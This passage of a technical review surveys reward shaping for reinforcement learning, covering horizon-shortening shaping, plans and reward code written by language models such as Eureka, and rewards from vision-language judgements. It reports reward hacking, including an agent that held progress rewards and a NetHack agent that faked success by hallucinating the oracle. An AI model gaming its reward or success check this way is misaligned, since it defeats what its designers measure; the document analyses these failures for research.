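The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the task is unchanged. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest expected r + γh(s′).

In the three-move key example, suppose h equals the optimal values (0.81 at the start, 0.9 with the key and 1 with the door open) and λ = 0.5. Picking up the key then gives an immediate reward of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The state with the key is still worth 0.9 in the altered task, and discounting it by the new factor of 0.45 adds another 0.405. The total is 0.81, the correct value of the start, with half coming from h and half from what the agent learns about the future.

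Lowering the discount factor shortens the horizon. An agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Multiplying γ by λ = 0.95 reduces this to about 17. Ordinary potential-based shaping leaves the discount factor unchanged, so the algorithm still has to work out consequences 100 steps away, even if the potential is perfect. Cheng and colleagues show that their altered task is equivalent to potential-based shaping with h as the potential, plus the lower discount factor. Because the discount factor changes, the invariance theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy for the original task is also best for the altered one.

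They restore it by raising λ towards 1 during training. In each round, the agent acts in the unaltered environment and stores what happened. The software then recomputes the stored rewards with the current λ and updates the policy using the discount factor λγ.

Shortening the horizon can introduce bias. Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall from the optimum is the sum of a regret term and a bias term. The regret measures how far the policy is from solving the altered task, and a short horizon makes it easier to reduce. The bias arises because the altered task differs from the original. If h is within ε of the true values everywhere, up to an additive constant, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². This bound grows quickly as λ falls and learning relies more on h. At γ = 0.99, it is about 35ε for λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε for λ = 0, though these are worst cases.

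A chain of ten cells shows what makes a guess good. The best policy always moves right, past a penalty, although a small reward lies close by on the left. With h = 0 and λ = 0.5, the agent is short-sighted and misses the best policy. It finds the best policy when h is the value function of a policy that moves at random, even though the random policy earns less from the starting cell than the short-sighted one. The random policy's values rise and fall along the chain in the same pattern as the true values. Using the short-sighted policy's value function as h misleads the agent at λ = 0.5 and becomes harmless only as λ approaches 1.

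### Why a low guess is safer than a high one

In the bound that Cheng and colleagues derive, guesses that are too low matter only in states that the optimal policy visits, while guesses that are too high matter in any state that the agent visits. The agent also seeks out states with high guesses.

Suppose h is 2 in a useless corner next to where the agent picked up the key. At λ = 0.5, each step spent in the corner earns 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, and staying there forever is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.55 = 1.64. Opening the door is worth only 0.9, so the agent stays in the corner. It prefers the corner until λ passes about 0.91. If h were 0 in the corner, the agent would lose no reward, because the best route does not go there.

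A low guess can still mislead if it is low in the wrong place. Lowering h only at the open door, from 1 to 0.2, reduces the value of opening the door to 0.54 at λ = 0.5, less than the 0.69 from repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. To rule out such cases, Cheng and colleagues ask that h be "improvable", meaning that in every state some action must satisfy r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s) on average. The lowered guess fails this test in the state with the key, where h is 0.9 but the best action gives only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. The value function of any actual policy passes, even if the policy is poor. A guess that passes can still mislead, as the one in the chain does, because the test removes the danger from overestimates but not from underestimates along the best route.

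This reverses the usual advice for planning programs. Search methods such as A* rely on heuristics that never underestimate a state's value, so that the search does not discard a good route too early.

In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues ran each method 30 times on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm received a reward of −1 per step until it reached a target, and h was based on −100 times the distance to the target. The standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, struggled with or without potential-based shaping, while the version with the shorter horizon learned much faster. On four tasks with frequent rewards, they fitted h to the returns in recordings of earlier policies. Learning sped up again, though only slightly for the running robot HalfCheetah, and a swimming robot may have settled on a worse policy. The best λ for a one-legged hopping robot stayed near 0.95 throughout,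 and performance fell when λ went above 0.98, which supports the claim that the shorter horizon caused the gain. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its λ schedule separately for each task after fixing the other settings.

### Asking a language model for the plan

Plan-based shaping needs someone to describe the task to a planning program, and a language model can replace some of that work. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked models for plans. For small grids, including a 5×5 DoorKey, they described the grid in text as if moves never failed and asked for the individual moves. For three longer tasks, Household, Mario and Minecraft, they supplied a symbolic description and asked for an ordered list of subgoals.

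The models of the time were poor at individual moves. Four models attempted three grids, and without help only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o produced any valid plan, both in an empty room. The researchers then added a verifier, a program that uses the environment's rules to reject impossible moves and prompts the model to try again. Even with the verifier, only GPT-3.5 solved DoorKey. Some models repeated legal but useless moves until they ran out of queries.

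Subgoals were easier to list. Without a verifier, Claude Haiku listed every subgoal of all three longer tasks. With a verifier, it did worse in Household, listing 47% of the subgoals on average. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some models are better at writing a whole plan than at adding one step at a time.

A plan can be turned into rewards by giving a potential to each state-action pair in a plan of moves, or by setting the potential to the number of subgoals achieved. The subgoal formula used in these experiments leaves out the discount factor, so strictly speaking the invariance guarantee does not cover it. Complete plans sped up learning considerably in DoorKey and in the three longer tasks, but made no difference in the empty room, where there was little to plan. Incomplete plans of moves did not help. A plan with only one of the four or five subgoals still worked better than no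 shaping, but helped less than a complete plan. When a subgoal is missing, the agent has a longer gap to explore, but a list of moves that stops short may never bring it near anything useful.

### Assigning every state to a stage

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, apply the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded episodes and cannot try anything new. They give ChatGPT 5.0 a map of a maze as a grid of symbols and ask for an ordered list of subtasks. The model must also assign every open cell to exactly one subtask, so its answer directly gives a stage number k for each position. For mazes with continuous movement, they divide the floor into one-metre cells. The potential is

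Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k)

where t is the number of steps taken and T is the step limit. At step 50 of 100, it is −0.5 in stage 1 and −0.25 in stage 2. With their discount factor of 0.991, crossing into stage 2 at that point earns about 0.25, staying in stage 1 costs 0.005, and falling back from stage 2 to stage 1 costs about 0.26. The software adds these rewards to the recorded data before training starts.

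On two simple grids every method reached the goal each time by the shortest route, and STO-RL needed fewer training iterations. The differences were larger in two mazes where the agent pushes a ball around. Each success rate below comes from 100 trials:

| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Implicit Q-learning, no shaping | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Imitation with the same subgoals | 0.21 | 0.58 |
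| Hierarchical implicit Q-learning | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| STO-RL | 0.68 | 0.55 |

STO-RL learns with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm, so the second row gives the cleanest measure of the shaping's effect. In the medium maze, imitation with the same subgoals did at least as well, though a gap of 0.03 could be due to chance with 100 trials. STO-RL's episodes there were about 26 steps shorter on average, counting both successes and failures.

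The method assumes that every successful route passes through the stages in order. In the four-room grid, two routes lead to the goal, and both fit this assumption because the model put both side rooms in stage 2. In the medium maze, the model's answer, which Gu and colleagues print, mistakenly makes the upper-right corridor stage 3 of 4. That corridor is a dead end, and the correct route goes straight from stage 2 to stage 4.

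This did limited harm because of the potential. At step 100 of 500, the agent earns about 0.033 for entering the dead end and loses the same amount when it leaves, while going directly to stage 4 earns about 0.05, so it gains nothing from the detour. Plans from Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max also gave competitive success rates despite some similar errors. All of these plans were mostly in the right order, so the test does not show what effect a reversed plan would have.

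Gu and colleagues state that their shaping preserves the best policy, but their proofs keep a non-zero potential at the end of the episode. An episode that times out in stage 1 ends with a potential of −1, and one that times out in stage 4 ends with −0.25. The agent therefore has a reason to fail late rather than early, even when this doesn't affect its chance of success. In a maze with one goal, this incentive probably helps more than it hurts, but the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't cover it.

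### Measuring progress within a stage

A stage number doesn't change until the agent reaches the next stage, so it gives no guidance within a stage. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) add a measure of progress within each stage in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*. In their method, PRM4RL, they give GPT-4o a description of a simulated robot and its task, and ask for a list of subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object". GPT-4o also writes two short Python functions. One identifies the current subtask from the robot's state, and the other measures how much of that subtask is complete, from 0 to 1. Language models can write whole reward functions, but here the code computes only the potential. This is the number of finished subtasks plus progress on the current one, so a robot halfway through its third subtask has a potential of 2.5.

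The training reward is the usual shaping reward for this potential, plus a bonus for success. The agent also receives the name of its current subtask, encoded as a vector, which serves much the same purpose as the state of a reward machine. The functions run without further calls to the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRM4RL on robot arm tasks in Meta-World and ManiSkill, with five runs per task. They compared it with ELLM, which rewards completed subtasks; Text2Reward, which uses a language model to write the reward function; and dense rewards that experts wrote for each task. PRM4RL did best on nearly all tasks. It succeeded almost every time at picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

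The potential form was essential. When the researchers rewarded the agent at every step for its current progress instead of the change in progress, success rose and then fell while the total reward kept rising, because the agent was reward hacking.

A printed example of GPT-4o's code, for the task of picking up an object and moving it to a goal, contains errors that would produce this pattern. Progress rises from 2 towards 3 while the arm carries the object, but drops to 1 when the object reaches the goal. If the reward were progress itself, an agent would receive nearly 3 per step by holding the object just short of the goal and only 1 per step at the goal. With the potential form, the same error subtracts about 2 once, on arrival. That penalty may slow learning, but the agent cannot gain by waiting. The code also measures progress on grasping by the height of the robot's hand, so raising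 an empty hand counts as progress. With the potential form, the agent loses this reward when it lowers the hand again.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language model errors could affect the method. They found that removing parts of the method, such as the subtask names, slows learning, but they did not measure the effect of deliberately wrong subtasks.

### Letting the advice fade

Nourzad and Joe-Wong's method, also called MIRA, changes how PPO uses the reward, but not the reward itself. Before training, they describe the task to a language model, o4-mini, and ask for useful subgoals and short sequences of moves, which takes about seven queries for DoorKey. They store the answers in a memory that links each sequence to its subgoal, a confidence score and an estimate of how much progress the sequence makes. When the agent finds a better sequence for a subgoal, it replaces the stored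 one. Most sequences that go unused for 100 episodes are deleted.

During training, the software compares each of the agent's moves with the stored sequences. A match gives the move a utility U, which is the product of the confidence, the estimated progress, the relevance of the subgoal and the closeness of the match. MIRA then changes the advantage A, PPO's estimate of how much better an action did than predicted, to

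ηA + ξU

where ξ shrinks towards 0 and η rises to 1. Early in a sparse-reward task A is close to zero, so U provides most of the guidance. If U is 0.45 and ξ is 0.4, a matching move gets a push of 0.18. Once ξ has fallen to 0.01, the push is 0.0045. Like the fading advice in PIES, this leaves the final stage of training to the task reward.

If no move matches the memory for several episodes, the software queries the language model, giving it only the agent's recent views. The software discards low-confidence answers and answers that change when it repeats the query.

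Nourzad and Joe-Wong averaged their results over four runs. In DoorKey and in a task with two doors that the agent must open in the right order, MIRA succeeded about twice as often as a hierarchical method that used skills learned in advance with a language model's help. In a DoorKey variant with distracting objects, Bhambri and colleagues' shaping gave faster progress than MIRA at first but levelled off at a lower return. LLM4Teach, which trains the agent to imitate a language model's choices, matched MIRA's final return in the same variant but used more than 500 queries, compared with about 30 for MIRA.

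Bad advice late in training did little damage in one test, where the researchers switched to Gemini Pro for the last phase and turned off the filter. Learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly. Their example again involves the problem of memory. They told both models that the agent had explored thoroughly and could see no key, and asked which action to discourage. The agent was probably already holding the key, so picking up was the sensible action to discourage. Gemini treated the agent as still searching for the key and discouraged toggling, the action that opens the door.

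Bad advice from the start was harder to undo. Gemma 3 built a memory that included advice to check the door after every pickup, which led to wasted steps and poor results even though the memory's influence faded. Claude Sonnet 4's cautious exploration caused a plateau, but the agent later recovered. The convergence proof covers the limit as ξ approaches 0, and does not guarantee that an agent trained on poor advice will find a good policy in the remaining time.

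## Reward functions written as code by language models

PRM4RL used model-written code only to compute a potential, but in other methods the code computes the whole reward. The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables, such as the positions of a robot's hand and of the object it should move. It writes a program that a person can read and edit, and the simulator runs it at every step to get the reward. For DoorKey, the program might return 0.3 while the agent holds the key, 0.6 once the door is open and 1 at the goal.

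### Templates and free-form programs

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, limited what the model could write. They first defined a set of simple reward terms by hand, each measuring the gap between some quantity and its target. The reward is

R = −Σ wᵢ × n(gapᵢ)

where n measures the size of a gap and wᵢ is the weight of that term. If the robot should raise its body to a height of ψ, the gap is its present height minus ψ. GPT-4 first filled in a template that described the motion in words, with blanks for numbers and choices. It then turned this description into code that set the targets and weights.

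Yu and colleagues used model-predictive control, so they did not need to train a policy. The controller uses a simulation to plan a short sequence of actions with a high reward, carries out the first one and plans again. A user can therefore watch the motion immediately and type a correction. The system reliably solved 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. A baseline in which the language model combined ready-made skills solved 50%.

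In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) dropped the predefined terms. They gave GPT-4 some helper functions and a description of the environment as a few Python classes, then had it write the reward as free-form code. The software ran each program and returned error messages to the model until the code worked, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. Free-form code can express rewards that a fixed set of terms cannot. When Xie and colleagues adapted the prompt from *Language to Rewards*, it worked on only two of their ManiSkill2 tasks, partly because its terms treat an object as a single point, which poorly describes objects such as office chairs.

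On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards trained policies about as well as expert-written rewards or better, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards. If a policy failed, a person could watch a video of it and comment in plain language. Two rounds of comments on one reward program for stacking cubes raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, but comments helped less when the first program was poor.

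### Eureka's search loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revisions. They looked for the reward function R that maximises

F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that the training algorithm produces from R, and F is a fitness score that measures success at the task. For a door-opening task, F could be the share of attempts that end with the door open. The benchmark supplies F, and the reward program never has to compute it. One round of the search has five steps:

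1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations.
2. It writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some contain errors, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. The software trains a policy with PPO on each working program.
4. It scores each policy with F and keeps the program with the highest score.
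5. It summarises that program's training run in text, listing the value of F and of each component of the reward at regular intervals. GPT-4 uses the program and the summary to write the next 16.

Ma and colleagues call the summary "reward reflection". The prompt includes advice on how to read it. If a component barely changes during training, the agent is failing to improve it, so the model should rescale, rewrite or delete it. The model should scale down any component that is much larger than the others. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should write a new program.

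They ran five independent searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400 candidates.

A printed example, for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, shows what a revision can fix. The first program added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revised program replaced this with exp(−10 × distance), which grows as a fingertip approaches. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but this is faulty too. The penalty is 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5 and only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so spinning much faster costs less. The search can tolerate such mistakes because it judges a program by the policy it produces. (*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) deals with diagnosing faulty reward code directly.)

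### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks required two robot hands, for example to pass an object from one to the other or unscrew a bottle cap. They compared Eureka's rewards with those the task designers had written for the benchmarks. They used the benchmarks' PPO settings, which had been tuned for the human-written rewards. Each candidate reward was used in one training run during the search, and each final reward in five new runs.

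Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), including 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks and all nine others. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure includes ties.

The second headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. It uses a normalised score:

(generated − sparse) ÷ |human − sparse|

Each term is the fitness reached by training on that reward, where "sparse" means training on F itself. If training on F reaches 2, the human reward 6 and the generated reward 8, the score is (8 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 1.5, meaning the generated reward's improvement over F is 50% larger than the human reward's. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few scores were extremely high. The upper limit makes the average more conservative. With the lower limit,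 any generated reward that did worse than training on F scores 0, no matter how much worse it did.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Reducing the summary to the fitness score alone lowered the average normalised score by 28.6% on the nine tasks outside the two-handed set, with larger losses for more complex robots. Writing 32 programs in a single round gave worse results than two rounds of 16, so the feedback helped more than extra first attempts. Rewards written by GPT-3.5 did worse than those written by GPT-4 but still matched the human-written rewards on most tasks.

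When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward, the resulting reward beat both the original and ordinary Eureka's on every task they tried, even where the original was poor. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

Good reward code was not always enough for learning a long task. A simulated hand learned to spin a pen in two stages, first turning the pen to random orientations and then following the sequence of orientations in a spin. With the same reward but without the first stage, the hand never completed a single cycle.

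### Is this human-level reward design?

The comparison gives Eureka a large advantage. Its search selects programs by F, the measure used in the final comparison, whereas the human reward was already fixed. If each generated program independently had a 5% chance of beating the human reward, at least one of 80 would beat it with probability 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or 98%. A designer who is usually worse than the expert can therefore win by keeping the best of many attempts. Eureka's rewards were worse than the human ones on average in the first round and overtook them during the search. The five new training runs reduce the risk of crediting a program for one lucky run, but the main results also take the best of the five searches.

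Several points support Ma and colleagues. The human rewards were finished work by specialists, and the training settings favoured those rewards. Such rewards also usually take many attempts. In a survey that the paper cites, 92% of reinforcement learning practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error. Nobody recorded how many training runs the human rewards took, so the difference in effort is unknown.

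Copying is also an unlikely explanation. The benchmarks came out around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, and most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones. In a few cases the correlation was negative, and the generated reward still did much better than the human-written one.

The results support the claim that a language model with a reliable success measure and hundreds of training runs can produce rewards as good as those experts had published for these benchmarks. They do not show that GPT-4 designs rewards as well as an expert with the same number of attempts. Testing this directly would require giving experts the same F, summaries and 400 runs.

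The method also requires F, which can be hard to write. A programmer can easily test whether a door is open, but not whether a robot runs naturally. For a running humanoid, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments. The resulting robot was slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait. *RDA* (2026) instead has a vision-language model examine the trained behaviour. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), this raised a model-judged score for following instructions on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids, from 0.47 with a Eureka baseline to 0.70.

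### Why generated code has no invariance guarantee

A generated reward function usually rewards the agent for being in a good state, while potential-based shaping rewards it for moving to a better one. The DoorKey program above, for example, returns 0.6 on every step with the door open and 1 at the goal, where the episode ends. At γ = 0.9, waiting beside the open door forever gives a discounted return of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6, so the best policy never enters the goal. If 0.6 were a potential instead, the shaping reward for each step of waiting would be −0.06.

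A larger reward for finishing can fix this. In the example it must exceed 6, and at γ = 0.99 it must exceed 60. *RDA* prompted its Eureka baseline to include a large one-time reward on success. This helps, but the model has to choose a large enough number, which the potential form does not require.

The generated program also typically replaces the task reward, so the 1999 theorem does not apply. A designer could restore the theorem's guarantee by keeping the task reward and using the program's output as a potential that is set to zero at the end of each episode. But then the program could no longer change which policies are optimal. For example, a jerky policy that was optimal under the task reward alone would remain optimal even if the program penalized jerky movement.

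Eureka relies on testing instead. If a reward leads the agent to wait beside the door, F is zero and the search discards the program. This test covers only what F measures, and only for the policy that one algorithm found in a limited training run. A longer run or a stronger algorithm might still exploit the same reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured how far generated rewards are from the dense rewards supplied with two benchmarks. Its distance measure ignores potential-based shaping, and a distance of zero means two rewards have the same optimal policies. On ten Meta-World tasks, rewards from Eureka and two similar methods had a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision did not reduce this distance, and rewards closer to the benchmark's own did not reliably train better policies. The search finds rewards that are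 easier to learn from but does not recover the benchmark's reward.

### Learning the step rewards from the final return

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, let the model choose what to measure but not how much each measurement should count. Their method, LaRe, is for tasks in which the agent receives only one number at the end of an episode. GPT-4o writes a function φ that takes the state and action and returns a short list of factors, typically about five, such as the height and stability of a robot's body. A neural network f then turns the factors at each step into a reward. Training adjusts f to minimise the average of

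(R(τ) − Σ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))²

where R(τ) is the return of episode τ and the sum runs over its steps. The step rewards of an episode should therefore add up to its return. The agent trains on these step rewards while f continues to learn.

Suppose φ returns a runner's speed and effort. In one episode speed adds up to 100 and effort to 40, and the return is 96. In another the totals are 50 and 60, and the return is 44. If f is a weighted sum, only weights of 1 for speed and −0.1 for effort fit both episodes. A step with a speed of 1.2 and an effort of 0.5 then earns 1.15, although the environment never gave a reward for any single step. The real f can also represent relationships more complicated than a weighted sum.

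To reduce errors, GPT-4o writes several versions of φ and combines them into an improved one. The software then runs the improved version on random states and returns any error messages. On four tasks that Qu and colleagues examined, between 0% and 40% of the functions ran before this check, and all ran after it.

The factors make the fitting problem much smaller. In a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, the state contains 376 numbers, while φ returned 5.6 factors on average. The factors also correlated more strongly with the true reward at each step (0.49 on average, compared with 0.20 for the raw state variables). LaRe learned better policies than earlier redistribution methods on four simulated robots and six multi-agent tasks. On some tasks it outperformed agents that received the true reward at every step. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors, such as stability, that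 the true reward leaves out.

These tests were easier than a task that rewards only success, because Qu and colleagues computed the final return by summing hidden step rewards, so even a poor episode had an informative total. In DoorKey, f would have nothing to learn from until the first success. Their proof that LaRe needs less data also assumes that the factors determine the true reward. If φ does not encode whether the door is open, f cannot reward the agent for opening it.

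LaRe comes closer than free-form code to guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same. The guarantee would hold if the step rewards added up exactly to the return in every possible episode, because every policy would then keep its average undiscounted return. In practice, f fits the returns only approximately, and only on episodes the agent has seen.

### The cost of the search

LaRe writes its function once, before training, while Eureka has to train a policy to evaluate each candidate, which accounts for most of its computation. Each Eureka search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so five searches on each of 29 tasks needed up to 145 days on one such machine. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports that in control tasks for robots and for systems such as power grids, evaluating one candidate can take hours and a full search can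 take hundreds of hours.

Search budgets still vary widely. *MLREF* (2026) runs three complete searches for each task and keeps the best result. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a Eureka-style baseline on GPT-6 Astra with only two rounds of two candidates each, to match the training budget of the paper's own method.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested how best to divide a small number of candidate reward functions into rounds. It ran Eureka on ten Meta-World tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing 16 candidates for each, in splits ranging from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made no difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round did worst. Feedback between rounds therefore seems to matter mainly on tasks that the first programs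 do not already solve.

CARD, a method from 2025, can reject a reward program without training a policy on it. It keeps recordings of earlier attempts and skips the training run if the new reward does not score the successful attempts above the failures. In the same comparison, CARD used about a tenth of the other methods' training steps and performed worse, but by less than such a large reduction in training would suggest.

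Li and colleagues reduced the number of candidate programs by making better use of past results. Earlier methods follow a fixed rule, such as showing the language model only the best program so far. In one such search with 128 candidates, 79% of the programs never appeared in a later prompt, so the model could not learn from their failures. Their system, ARBO, gives a language model agent access to every program, its score, the training curve of each reward component and any error messages. The agent can search these files and keep notes on suspected causes of failure before it writes the next batch. It cannot alter the scores or start training runs. A separate schedule determines when the agent refines the best program and when it tries a new approach, because it might otherwise keep refining the same one.

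They compared ARBO with five other search methods on ten of the two-handed tasks, using the same language model and 128 candidates per method:

| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Success signal only | 1.4% |
| REvolve, which evolves a population of programs | 65.5% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ARBO | 91.8% |

After 64 candidates, ARBO had passed the final score of every other method. The 29.9% improvement reported in the abstract is over the average of the five methods, and the improvement over Eureka, the best of them, is 16%. The scores are the best found during each search, so lucky training runs raise them for every method.

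ARBO's advantage depended on the task and the language model. In traffic-light control, where feedback arrives at every step, all the methods reached nearly the same final performance. When Li and colleagues switched ARBO to a language model without step-by-step reasoning, ARBO barely improved on the reference reward.

### Outside simulation

Most of these searches rely on a simulator that can run many copies of a robot at once and reset them instantly. Researchers often search in simulation and then move the finished policy to a real robot, as Xie and colleagues did with an arm that picked up and stacked cubes. DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka, prepares for this move by prompting the language model to write a reward that encourages safe, smooth motion. It then tests how far each physical property, such as friction, can change before the policy fails. The language model uses these limits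 to choose how much to vary the simulation during further training, and the researchers compare the resulting policies on the real robot.

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, also trained in simulation, but replaced the fitness score with a model's comments on videos of the trained policy. This suits requests such as "walk forward with a trot", because a robot could move forward without trotting, for example by dragging its back legs. On a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2, ROOT's trot scored 86.8% on a measure combining survival, speed, footfall pattern and smoothness, compared with 79.6% for Eureka. For a spider-like creep, however, ROOT scored 35.5%, compared with 54.4% for a method that learns its reward from a language model's preferences. The team also ran the trotting policy on a physical Go2.

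Trials are slower when learning directly on real robots, and someone has to reset the scene and judge the result. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids policy training by having a model revise the robot's control code after each trial. Adaptation then requires far fewer resources, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from extensive reinforcement learning.

In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents first build an automatic success check, a reset procedure and safety limits, which a simulator would normally supply. People assess these and the agents correct them. The agents then improve the robot's policy through real trials without further human effort. They did this on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and inserting pins. Adding more robots shortened the time to reach a given level of performance.

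## Rewards from judgements by language and vision-language models

Reward code uses variables such as the angle of a door hinge. An agent that receives only camera images or a game's text may not have these variables, and some states, such as a neatly folded cloth, are hard to describe with variables. A language or vision-language model can instead judge the observation directly. Researchers turn its judgement into a reward by measuring how closely the observation matches a description of the goal, by asking the model for a numerical score, or by asking it which of two observations is closer to the goal.

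### From a judgement to a number

The first method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image. Items with related meanings get similar lists. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, can embed a camera image and a phrase such as "the door is open" in the same space. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists u and g:

r = (u · g) ÷ (|u| |g|)

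For u = (3, 4) and g = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. The calculation takes little compute, but an image of a closed door may score almost as high as an image of an open one.

The second method asks the model for a score, for example from 0 to 1, and uses the answer as the reward. The third collects preference labels. A second, smaller network then learns a score r for each observation from these labels, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons:

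P(b preferred to a) = e^r(b) ÷ (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If r(a) = 1 and r(b) = 2, the predicted probability that the judge prefers b is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the training labels as probable as possible. The trained network can then score any new observation without querying the judge again.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant such as 10 to every score doesn't change its result, and the labels don't determine which constant is right. The constant matters if the agent receives the score as its reward at every step. With a large positive constant, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, and with a negative one it gains by ending the episode early.

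### ELLM and Motif

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) tested an early system, ELLM, in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. ELLM described the agent's surroundings in text and asked the language model Codex to suggest goals. It also captioned each of the agent's actions. If a caption's embedding was similar enough to that of a suggested goal, the agent received a reward equal to the similarity. The agent could earn each goal's reward only once per episode, and this limit proved essential.

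About 65% of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable at that moment. Another 14% did not fit the situation, 16% made little sense, and most of the rest were sensible but impossible in the game, such as building a house. Without any task reward, the agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with nine for agents rewarded for the achievements themselves.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used preference labels in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every attempt. Short messages such as "The door opens." appear on 10% to 20% of the game's screens. The researchers showed pairs of messages from recorded games to the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 and fitted a reward to its choices. They set low scores to zero and reduced the reward each time a message recurred within an episode.

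Agents trained on this reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The score gives agents an incentive to descend quickly, although deeper levels have more dangerous monsters. The agents trained on the preference reward fought more, gained more experience and lived longer. Adding the game score to the reward raised the final score further.

In a harder task the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. With both rewards combined, it succeeded in about 30% of attempts, whereas earlier methods had made no progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Other monsters then appeared as random characters. If the agent didn't attack them, one sometimes looked like the oracle, and the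 software counted the task as complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick. The preference reward taught the agent survival skills, which it used to exploit a faulty success check. Potential-based shaping would not have ruled this out, since the agent earned the task reward itself by hallucinating the oracle. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon to find the real oracle. Motif also performed well, though with a lower success rate, in a version of the task that did not count hallucinated successes.

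### Comparing images

A robot's camera doesn't supply captions as NetHack does, so RL-VLM-F (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to compare images of the agent's own behaviour. In response to one prompt, the model describes how well each image achieves the goal. In response to a second, it turns that description into a label: first image, second image or no difference. RL-VLM-F discards pairs labelled as no different. It retrains the reward network at regular intervals and recomputes the rewards of stored moves, so the labels keep up with what the agent has learned to do.

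They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. It did better than both CLIP similarity and directly requested scores on all seven. On every task except cloth folding, it did at least as well as the same procedure with labels computed from the benchmark's own reward.

The labels were more reliable when the two images differed more in progress. The learned reward should have risen steadily along an expert's path, but it had many dips, and in a task of sweeping a cube into a hole it did not peak at the end.

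Asking the vision-language model to score each image directly failed on the drawer-opening task because most early images show a closed drawer and receive a score of 0. A network trained to predict these scores can keep its error low by predicting 0 for every image. The resulting reward stayed at zero even while an expert opened the drawer.

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that this weakness comes partly from the way the network learns. In their method, a vision-language model rates each image or short sequence on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". Every training batch includes examples of every rating, and rare ratings get more weight. The training loss is the mean absolute error, which limits the damage from a wrong label. When the probability the network gives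 a label falls from 50% to 1%, the usual cross-entropy loss rises from 0.69 to 4.6, while the mean absolute error rises only from 1 to 1.98.

With these changes, ratings outperformed earlier rewards based on vision-language models. Ratings also require the model to process only one image or sequence at a time, so no queries are wasted on pairs of images that look alike.

### Four kinds of reward in four domains

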